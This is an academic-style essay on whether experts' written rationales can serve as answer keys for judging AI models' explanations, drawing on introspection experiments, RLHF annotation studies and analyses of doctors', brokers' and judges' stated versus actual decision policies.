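### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

A defender of expert rationales can accept nearly all of this. Philosophers distinguish the reasons that justify an action from the reasons that explain why someone did it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. But the government may have acted because officials had invested in a low-sugar drinks company. That motive doesn't weaken the health argument.

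Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, note that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, encyclopedia entry, 2002). A cardiologist might suspect angina because a patient reminds her of one she saw last week, and then write that exertion brings on his pain and rest relieves it. Her explanation is a false report of her thinking but an excellent argument for angina, and other doctors can check that argument against the record.

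The defender therefore gives up the claim about how the model works and keeps the claim about soundness. The objection that valid reasoning can take different routes still applies, since a key can omit a valid argument. But most of the other objections are about how the model works, which the defender no longer uses the key to judge.

In *Why do humans reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and evaluate other people's arguments. They follow the philosopher Gilbert Harman in warning against confusing the causal steps by which someone reaches a conclusion with the logical steps of an argument for it. If they are right, a physician's rationale is mainly something for other physicians to evaluate, and it could easily be a poor record of her thinking.

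But their theory also predicts faults in the keys. *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) describes people as biased and lazy when they produce reasons. They look for reasons that support their own side and settle for fairly weak ones until someone objects. They are more demanding when they evaluate other people's reasons. On the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, about 10% of people succeed alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that 80% got it right when they worked in groups. Transcripts suggest that most changed their minds only once the others had thoroughly convinced them.

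Even without the evolutionary story, this result suggests that a key one physician writes alone is weaker than one colleagues have argued over. It also suggests that experts would be better used to attack the model's argument directly than to compare it with one they wrote earlier. But the result comes from a puzzle with a provably correct answer, and discussion helps most when people disagree. Mercier and Sperber say that a group whose members already agree tends to become more confident in its view. Two cardiologists who both learned that relief with nitroglycerin points to the heart would probably approve that inference.

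### Experts as evidence or as authority

How much weight an expert's reasons should carry also depends on the expert's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks this about the people whose judgments of model outputs developers use in training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These annotators might be:

- extending the designers' own views to new cases, so that the designers can overrule them at will
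- supplying evidence about some fact, which the designers would be irrational to ignore
- exercising authority, as a representative group with standing to decide how the system should behave

Coyne's distinction concerns judgments of outputs, but it also applies well to rationales. In one of Coyne's examples, whether a model has the right dose of a medicine, annotators supply evidence. Physicians are worth consulting because they tend to be right about doses, but a good clinical trial can outweigh their judgment. Yet a benchmark that deducts a point wherever a model departs from the physician's rationale treats that rationale as final. Such scoring would make sense if physicians could decide which arguments are sound, but they have no such authority.

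Courts are a harder case because they have legal authority. The European Court of Human Rights can settle whether a state violated someone's rights, and its published grounds matter partly because the Court gave them. This authority comes from its office, whereas Coyne's annotators would get theirs from representing the public. A legal benchmark might reasonably treat the Court's reasoning as more than evidence of what the law is, but the Court has no authority on whether a model used the reasons it wrote.

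### What the defense needs

An answer key for judging whether reasoning is sound needs correct reasons and enough of them, and it is easy to underestimate how many that takes. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto if it counts in favor of something but other reasons can outweigh it. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment it would cause someone is a reason not to. Likewise, pain on exertion is a reason to diagnose angina, and a clean scan of the heart's arteries is a reason to doubt that diagnosis.

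Tan notes that researchers often ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label, and Mercier and Sperber would expect experts to favor their own side even without that instruction. Rationales collected this way can be accurate, yet a model can get full marks against them while ignoring contrary evidence, such as a scan. To serve as a standard for good argument, rationales must also include the reasons against the conclusion and explain why those reasons don't overturn it.

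Even a perfect set of human rationales cannot show what produced a model's answer, and sometimes that is what people need to know. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The explanation could give respectable reasons when the prediction was actually based on the defendant's postcode.

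*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of bias to hold models to standards that humans would not meet either, and judges may be no better than models at reporting what influenced their decisions. But a judge who relies on a model's explanation still needs it to be faithful, because a false one will mislead the judge whether or not judges can explain themselves.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

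Herrewijnen and colleagues propose instead judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They would treat a model's self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers could then compare doctors who see the explanations with doctors who don't, on accuracy, time taken and how often they wrongly override the model. This comparison wouldn't need a reference rationale, so it wouldn't penalize a good argument that no expert had written. The paper is a position piece and proposes these experiments without running any.

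They say that the value of self-explanations lies "not in revealing how a model reached a conclusion", but also that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, and that usefulness complements faithfulness without replacing it. These claims are in tension, but they can be true of different uses. A doctor who can check every step against the record can act on the argument, however the model reached its answer. If she has to take some steps on trust, or wants to know how the model will treat the next patient, she needs to know how it reached the answer.

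Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though none of the explanations would be faithful.

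Usefulness also depends on how well people judge arguments, and the evidence on this is less encouraging than Mercier and Sperber's. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Researchers could easily miss this in an experiment with few wrong answers, and persuasive explanations would then look more useful than they are.

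## Experiments on whether people know the reasons for their choices

An expert can write down what influenced her judgment only if she knows what it was. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge for decades, mostly on students, shoppers and online volunteers. They set up a choice so that they can tell what influenced it, ask people to explain their choice, and check whether the explanation is right.

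### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

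They also describe an older experiment that is closer to expert problem-solving. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord before he gave the hint. Maier had shown that the twirling didn't help, but all of these people credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

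Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Their answers come from theories of behavior that they share with the people around them. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because of the people there may just be stating why people generally enjoy parties, after quickly checking that none of her enemies were there.

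If that is right, a stranger should be able to explain a person's choice about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

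| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report counts as evidence of self-observation only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

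The experiment is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears from the table. Each correlation covers only five details and uses group averages, so it can't show whether any one reader knew what had influenced her. The question was also unusually hard. Each woman read only one version of the file, so to say how the spilled coffee had affected her, she had to imagine how she would have felt about an applicant who hadn't spilled any. Introspection could not have revealed the effect, which the researchers could measure by comparing groups.

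Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own guesses about those influences turned out no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said that people might do better if researchers told them to watch their own thinking or interrupted them during a decision.

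### What counts as a fair test

In 2014, Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that many experiments of this kind test awareness badly. They set out four requirements for a good test:

- **Reliability:** things that don't affect the choice, such as embarrassment, shouldn't affect the report.
- **Relevance:** the questions should concern the information that people actually used.
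- **Immediacy:** people should report during the choice, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the same reminders in front of them when they report as when they chose.

Following Smith and Miller (1978), they say that the stockings experiment fails on relevance. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. She compared quality at every step, so she is telling the truth when she says she chose on quality. Position only determined the order in which she looked. Similarly, someone who views four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't chosen it because of the day of the week.

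*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection concerns only the process.

This is a good defense of the shoppers' honesty, though nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs this way. It does less to show that their reasons are useful. If a shopper says she chose on quality, we would expect her to pick the same pair after we rearranged the table, but she would probably pick whichever pair was now on the right. Similarly, a doctor who works down a list of possible diagnoses and keeps the last one that fits could truthfully cite the patient's symptoms, yet she might have given a different diagnosis if the list had been reversed. Her rationale would describe her thoughts accurately but leave out something that determined her answer. The shoppers' reasons were also unsound, even if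 sincere, because the stockings on the right weren't better.

Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people predicted their own judgments better than observers could. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision-making they reviewed.

An experiment published after their review suggests that this goes a bit too far. *The Influence of Contextual Cues in Judgment Formation* (Jacoby and Galak, 2016) reports a study of 405 shoppers, originally run as evidence for a court case. Each shopper watched a video of a walk through a supermarket, examined a container of preserved grapefruit and said whether the fruit was fresh or preserved. When the video ended in the fresh produce section and the see-through container was chilled, 52% said the fruit was fresh, compared with 32% when the same container came from the canned food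 aisle and was at room temperature. The difference suggests that about 20 of the 54 people who said "fresh" in the first group would not have said so in the second. None of the 54 gave the store location as a reason, and most cited the look of the fruit.

Shoppers in another group did notice a cue of this kind, though. They got a can, and of the 122 who judged its contents to be preserved, 100 said it was because the fruit was canned. People know that cans are used to preserve food, so this fits the view that people report the influences they find plausible. It also means that the plausible influences they report can be real.

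### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In the stockings experiment, researchers could see that position mattered across the whole group, but they couldn't say that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this with a card trick:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive.
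2. Behind each photograph is a hidden card showing the other face.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across to the participant, covering the original with his sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the face he rejected and explains why he chose it.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenters switched the faces in three of them. They excluded two people who noticed the trick because it was performed clumsily, which left 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when switches they identified in later interviews are included. They were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

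Some explanations were plainly invented, since they cited features that only the rejected face had. Other participants described the face they had originally picked. One said he had chosen a woman because she smiled, while holding a picture of a solemn one. Independent raters found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations for switched and unswitched choices.

This result shows that we can't tell an invented reason from a true one by how detailed or confident it sounds. Anybody who tried to pick out the accurate reports in a collection of expert rationales by reading them would face the same problem. The result doesn't support the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people usually invent their reasons. Someone who can be tricked into inventing a reason may still give true reasons when nobody is tricking them.

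The low detection rate also depends on the setting, since the choice mattered little and participants had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them. Still, participants overestimated their own vigilance, as 84% of those who noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a switch.

The group later repeated the trick with shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. People are better at noticing changes to opinions they care about. In an experiment on moral and political attitudes, participants immediately noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

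### Annotators who justified the wrong response

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to RLHF annotation, a task much closer to writing reference rationales. Annotators often pick the better of two responses from a model. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to compare 20 pairs each. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants their chosen response on a new page and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four of these pages, Wu instead showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

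In only 18 of the 200 justifications did an annotator say that it was the wrong response. The other 91% passed without comment, and 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps. Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| What the justification did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response the annotator had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
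| Described the rejected response now on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator justified choosing this answer by praising it for giving "specific and accurate information", although they had not chosen it and its astronomy was wrong.

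The 91% figure does not measure how many of the annotators' reasons were made up. In 69 cases, the justification matched the original choice, so it may well have accurately explained that choice. Perhaps these annotators were writing from memory and barely looked at the page. Wu interprets these cases as a kind of implicit detection. Only the 42 justifications that described the rejected response are clear inventions, and the 71 vague ones could have fit almost any response.

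Even the claim that annotators didn't notice the swaps is uncertain. Nine people who had flagged none described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed something wrong during the task and decided not to challenge the website that was paying them. Language models did the initial coding, and although Wu checked the classifications by hand, a second round of review changed 13 of them.

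The annotators probably had weak preferences about many of the pairs. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about half the time for random choices. People can justify either response more easily when neither seems much better.

The experiment is more relevant to rationales than to preferences, because the annotators made their choices before the swap. A missed swap therefore spoils the written reason but not the choice, although Wu presents missed swaps as a threat to the choices that developers train on. In at least a fifth of the swapped cases, annotators wrote a justification based on the text in front of them and the label attached to it. Annotators do much the same when they highlight words to support a label they have been given.

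Wu also told fifteen language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. But the models could read their earlier answers, and four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often when those answers had given a choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A model can therefore correct a false claim about its choice by rereading what it wrote, so the correction is weak evidence that it knows why it chose.

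### When writing reasons changes the judgment

Asking people for their reasons before they choose, rather than after, can change what they choose. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings barely agreed with the tasters' rankings (a correlation of 0.11), while the ratings of students who wrote no reasons agreed fairly well (0.55).

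Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit. Wilson and other colleagues had similarly found that when people analyzed why they liked a puzzle before rating it, their rating was a worse predictor of how long they then played with it.

This creates a problem for anyone collecting expert rationales. A physician who has to write out her steps before giving a diagnosis might actually use those steps, so her rationale would be accurate. But she might have diagnosed the patient differently on the ward, where she doesn't have to write out her steps. The rationale would then describe a way of judging that the request had produced. The effect may well be smaller in experts than in students tasting jam, who have few settled standards to fall back on. For some tasks the change would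 also be welcome, such as when writing out a calculation corrects an engineer's first impression of a bridge.

Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that the reliability of people's reports about their thinking depends on what researchers ask them to say and when. Someone adding 47 and 38 can say "seven and eight is fifteen, carry the one" while doing it. She is only voicing what is already on her mind, so talking may slow her down but shouldn't change her method. If a researcher asks why she does it that way, she has to think about something new. If the researcher asks an hour later, she also has to remember what she did, and she may fill gaps in her memory with what she thinks she must have done.

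On this view, the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are unsurprising, because the two researchers asked people to explain influences that may never have been on their minds. But thinking aloud doesn't reveal everything either, because people can't voice what they aren't attending to. Ericsson and Simon noted that practice makes steps automatic, so that people stop attending to them. A cardiologist who sees the problem in a heart tracing at once could therefore have less to report than a student who has to work through every step.

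The expert rationales in benchmarks are mostly explanations written for a reader, often by someone who already knows the answer. Ericsson and Simon's argument for trusting what people say while thinking aloud therefore gives these rationales little support.

### People who knew their own weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do know how they choose. In each of three studies, about 300 people made 100 choices between two options, either homes to rent or films. A table described each option by nine labeled attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute.

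To check these reports, Morris and colleagues worked out from the choices themselves how much weight each person had given to each attribute. In the standard model of such choices, the value of home A is:

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Here a₁ to a₉ are the home's scores on the nine attributes, scaled from 0 to 1, and w₁ to w₉ are the person's weights. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A big home with a poor kitchen (size 0.9, kitchen 0.1) is worth 0.695 to her, and a medium one with a perfect kitchen (size 0.5, kitchen 1.0) is worth 0.575, so she picks the big one.

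Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone chooses this way, but only 40% of these participants did. The others used one or more of three shortcuts:

- looking at a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- asking only which home was better on each attribute, without considering by how much

The shortcuts can change which option a person chooses. If the person in the example weighted size and kitchen equally, they would choose the medium home. A researcher who assumed the wrong method would infer the wrong weights, and might then wrongly conclude that the participant had misreported their own.

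Morris and colleagues compared each person's stated weights with the weights they inferred from that person's choices:

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most important attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
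| Share who named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Anyone who used a single attribute could get a nearly perfect correlation just by naming it. But the result doesn't depend on these people, because leaving them out lowers the averages only a little. People knew less about the method they used to choose. Between a third and a half named it correctly, compared with about one in six expected by chance.

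Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, senior faculty predicted only 0.32, and nobody predicted above 0.80. The scientists seem to have been too pessimistic about this kind of self-knowledge, but their prediction that 36% of participants would name their full method was almost exactly right.

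The studies also included the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for correctly reporting that person's weights. They had much more information than the outsiders who guessed about the job applicant. Even so, they scored about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was on average 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the people who had made the choices.

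Participants may have had an advantage because they already knew their own tastes. A woman who has always hated small homes could report a high weight for size without observing her decisions. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely to explain everything, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled a participant demographically did no better than other observers. How someone arrives at a rationale may not matter much for judging its accuracy, since a report based on memory of past habits can be as true as one based on introspection. It would matter in the unusual case where someone departs from her habits without noticing.

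These results can be consistent with those of the stockings study because the researchers asked about different things. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, participants only had to report on influences from a list in front of them. The researchers shuffled the rows of the table on every trial and didn't ask whether their order had affected participants. A person could know precisely how she traded size against traffic without knowing that she favored whatever came last. Likewise, a cardiologist might know how much weight she gave to exertion and rest without knowing that the clinic's name at the top of the note had already made her think of the heart.

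### From volunteers to experts

Morris and colleagues also made accurate reporting fairly easy. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, made them wait seven seconds before each choice, and asked for the reports right after the last one. Participants rated a fixed list of attributes. They also described their choices in their own words, which is the form most expert rationales take, but the published analysis doesn't cover those descriptions. A person could rate all nine attributes accurately when prompted and still mention only two in a paragraph.

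The conditions resemble some expert work more than others. A doctor who reads a row of labeled blood results and immediately explains her conclusion is in much the same position as someone choosing a home from a table. Her explanation is likely to be more accurate than it would be if she had been struck by how ill a patient looked, since she would have no label for what she saw and might write up the case a week later, when she knew how it ended.

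Unlike volunteers choosing a film, experts are also trained in what their reasons ought to be. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each factor, and suggested that they were reciting rules they had learned. They proposed asking a stockbroker what weights the broker at the next desk uses. If that answer predicts his own decisions as well as his report of his own weights does, his report shows only that he knows the rules of his trade. Such a report is accurate only when he follows those rules.

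We also can't simply pick out the experts who have the most insight. Accuracy in Morris and colleagues' studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of their measures predicted who would do well, including questionnaires about how much insight people felt they had. An expert who is sure of her reasons may be no better at reporting them than a colleague who is unsure.

None of the choice-blindness experiments described here tested professionals judging cases in their own field, and Wu acknowledges that professional annotators might behave differently from the people on Prolific. Experts might catch more swaps because they hold firmer views, as people did with their moral opinions. But they might also find it easier to justify a diagnosis they never made, because they know more arguments for it.

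## Experts' stated reasons compared with their actual decisions

Researchers can test professionals' self-knowledge without deceiving them. For example, they give a doctor a long series of cases and estimate from her decisions how much weight she gave each cue, which is a piece of information such as the patient's age. They then ask her how much weight she gave each one. The weights she reports are her stated policy, and the weights researchers estimate are her inferred policy. When the two differ, either her account or the estimate may be wrong.

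### How to infer a policy

A doctor might say how likely she would be to prescribe a cholesterol drug to each of four patients who differ only in cholesterol level and family history of heart disease.

| | Family history | No family history |
|---|---|---|
| Very high cholesterol | 80% | 76% |
| Moderately high cholesterol | 40% | 36% |

Very high cholesterol adds 40 percentage points and a family history adds 4. If the expert says the two mattered about equally, we have good reason to doubt her.

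Real studies have more cues, so researchers use multiple linear regression. With 13 cues, x₁ to x₁₃, they treat the doctor's rating J of a case as the same kind of weighted sum that Morris and colleagues used for homes, plus an error e:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃ + e

A computer finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over all the cases. Age is measured in years and cholesterol in millimoles per liter, so researchers usually put the weights on a common scale. They multiply each b by the standard deviation of its cue (how much the cue typically varies between cases) and divide by the standard deviation of the ratings. For the doctor in the table, the standardized weights would be almost 1 for cholesterol and 0.10 for family history.

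The cues have to vary independently. If every patient with a family history also had very high cholesterol, nobody could tell which of the two the clinician was responding to.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond pioneered the framework behind this kind of analysis of clinical judgment, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). Researchers have since used it to study many professions.

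### Family doctors and a cholesterol drug

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) compared the policies that 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, said they followed with the policies inferred from their decisions. Each doctor read descriptions of the same 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol and marked on a line from 0% to 100% how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each description contained 13 cues, whose values the researchers generated so that the correlation between any two cues was below 0.20. Afterwards, an interviewer asked each doctor in which direction each cue had influenced their decisions and had them rate its influence from 0 to 10.

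Thirty-three doctors gave usable judgments, and 34 described their policies:

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe | Significant positive weight in their decisions | Median rating of its influence | Average inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 of 34 | 31 of 33 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 of 34 | 7 of 33 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 of 34 | 20 of 33 | 7 | 0.15 |
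| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 of 34 | 6 of 33 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Patient's wish for treatment | 27 of 34 | 16 of 33 | 6 | 0.17 |
| High blood pressure | 27 of 34 | 7 of 33 | 6 | 0.06 |

Nearly all the doctors said that family history had counted in favor of the drug, but this effect was detectable in the decisions of only about a fifth of them. Their accounts were more accurate for diabetes and most accurate for cholesterol.

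Doctors often said they had used a cue when they hadn't, but they were usually right when they said they had ignored one. Statements like "I took no notice of his job" are therefore probably the most believable kind in a doctor's rationale, though few rationales include them.

The patient's own wishes had the largest average weight after cholesterol, slightly ahead of diabetes. Although smoking raises the risk of heart disease, a possible reason to prescribe the drug, 19 doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers, and 11 of the 33 showed this in their decisions. Some told the interviewer that lowering a smoker's cholesterol was a waste of money because the smoking was so much more dangerous. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit, or asked, in effect, why they should help someone who wouldn't help himself. These doctors knew their reasons well, but perhaps fewer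 of them would have written that last one down for a benchmark.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were medically relevant but found it too hard to weigh them all in their heads. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on this and related experiments, Harries (1995) found that, on average, the doctors' judgments depended on only about four of the twelve or thirteen cues they had.

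### If the doctors' reasons became the answer key

Most of the Plymouth doctors said they had used eleven of the thirteen cues, all except the patient's occupation and personality. A benchmark could use those eleven as its reference steps and score models by recall.

One model reproduces a typical doctor's decisions exactly, uses the same four cues, and lists them accurately. Its recall is at most 4/11, or 36%. Another model uses only the cholesterol level but lists all eleven cues, so it scores 100%. Training the accurate model to score higher would probably teach it to mention family history long before it learned to use that cue.

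The truthful model seems to deserve its low mark, because a good argument for or against this drug should take account of family history. Harries found that doctors agreed more in their stated policies than in the policies inferred from their decisions, as we would expect if the statements came partly from shared training. Those statements may describe better medicine than the doctors practiced. But then the doctors' own decisions also deserve a low mark, and a model that decides differently from them gets full marks.

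### Looking at a fact without using it

The doctors weren't necessarily making their reasons up. Another experiment suggests where the reasons came from.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 family doctors chose which information to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. The researchers measured how often each doctor looked at each piece of information and how much it changed the decision. The importance that doctors had assigned to each piece roughly corresponded to how often they looked at it, but not to how much it changed their decisions.

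A doctor who says "I considered his family history" may be telling the truth even if she noted that the patient's father had had a heart attack and then made much the same decision she would have made without knowing it. Experts rarely distinguish in their rationales between what they considered and what made a difference, and a reader who sees family history listed among the reasons for a prescription will naturally assume that it made a difference.

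In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values* (Backlund, Skånér and colleagues, 2004), 20 Swedish family doctors thought aloud while working through six cases of patients with high cholesterol. In the most common type of statement, the doctor read out or recalled a piece of information without saying whether it counted for or against the drug. Someone who turned such a transcript into a list of reasons would get a long, impressive-looking list, even though the doctor may not have used many of the items as reasons.

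Harries's thesis supports two explanations together. Doctors report what they remember paying attention to, and their ideal of how such a decision should go guides where they look. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's suspicion that professionals recite the rules they have learned, except that here the rules do affect what the doctor reads.

### Brokers, judges and burglars

In an early test, described in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two young stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale, according to how likely the share price was to rise substantially. He described each company with eleven facts, each of which had two possible values, such as a high or low dividend. One of the brokers, Broker A, had chosen the eleven facts as the minimum he needed, and he could explain at length why each one belonged. But only six had a significant effect on his ratings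 when Slovic considered them one at a time.

Slovic then asked both brokers to divide 100 points among the facts according to their importance. Whether the brokers knew their own weights depends on how one measures importance. One measure is how far a fact shifts the average rating. Good prospects for the coming year raised Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points and a good past year raised it by 0.43, so prospects were about five times as important. Another is the share of the variation in the ratings that a fact explains, which depends on the square of the shift. Prospects explained 33.4% of the variation and the past year explained 1.3%, so by this measure prospects were about 26 times as important.

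Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to the first measure, and the other broker's were less close. Neither broker's weights matched the second. Slovic preferred the first measure, partly because experts should have some insight into their own weighting. That may be a sensible way to choose a measure, but it assumes some insight, so Broker A's close match can't also count as independent evidence that he had it.

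Law is a more worrying case, because judges are supposed to decide for the reasons they give. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* tested two models of bail decisions in two courts. A simple rule of thumb predicted the decisions better than a model that followed the principles of due process and combined the relevant information about a case. The study described the judges as "passing the buck" because they relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided.

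The police and prosecutors' decisions weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the case either, so it is hard to defend the judges on the grounds that the police and prosecutors had already weighed the facts. If a judge follows the prosecution and then writes a rationale about the seriousness of the charge, the rationale may be legally sound but leave out what determined the decision. This evidence is weaker than the Plymouth study's in one respect, because judges and prosecutors may both have responded to something the researchers didn't record.

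*Improving procedural fairness in housing possession cases* (Whitehouse, Bright and Dhami, 2019), a later British study, looked at hearings in which social landlords seek possession because a tenant is behind on rent. It similarly reports that judges believe they are making the rational decisions the law requires, but that their actual decision-making is very different.

Burglars seem to be better at identifying what drives their judgments. In *Simply criminal*, burglars judged whether houses were occupied. A rule of thumb that could settle a case on a single cue predicted their judgments better than a formula that weighs and adds all the cues. The most important cue was whether a vehicle was at the house, which was also the best actual sign that someone was home. Most burglars correctly named the cue that mattered most in the model of their own judgments. People can presumably identify their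 reasons more easily when they rely mainly on one. The people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' experiments also had this advantage when they used a single attribute.

In a review of earlier studies of students and professionals, Harries describes people's insight into their own judgments as moderate overall. The studies compared the weight people said they gave each cue, or piece of information, with the weight inferred from their decisions. The average correlation between the two was 0.20 in one study of students judging jobs, but between 0.76 and 0.86 in the groups tested by Luckett and Hirst. People tended to overstate the weight they gave minor cues and understate the weight they gave the few that mattered most. In one study, 98% of participants said they had used all four available cues, but only 26% had.

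A demanding test is whether a person's stated weights predict their judgments better than equal weights for every cue, which require no self-knowledge. In most of the studies that Harries reviews, the stated weights predicted judgments better. But when Kirwan and colleagues ran this test with 89 physicians assessing rheumatoid arthritis, equal weights did better for 49 of them.

### Is the doctor wrong, or the equation?

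All these comparisons treat the inferred policy as the truth about the expert, and there are several reasons to be careful with that.

The main figures from Plymouth count statistically significant weights, but a weight can be nonzero without being significant. With 130 cases and 13 nearly independent cues, the standard error of a standardized weight is roughly √((1 − R²)/116), where R² is the share of the variation in a doctor's ratings that the equation explains. If R² is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.066, and only weights beyond about 0.13 in either direction are significant. If a doctor's true weight for family history were 0.10, the estimated weight would not be significant about two times in three.

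The count of 7 of 33 probably understates how many doctors used family history, because many of the 26 without a significant positive weight likely used it a little. The average weight across all 33 doctors was 0.06. If those 26 had averaged zero, the other seven would need to have averaged about 0.28, nearly twice the average weight of diabetes.

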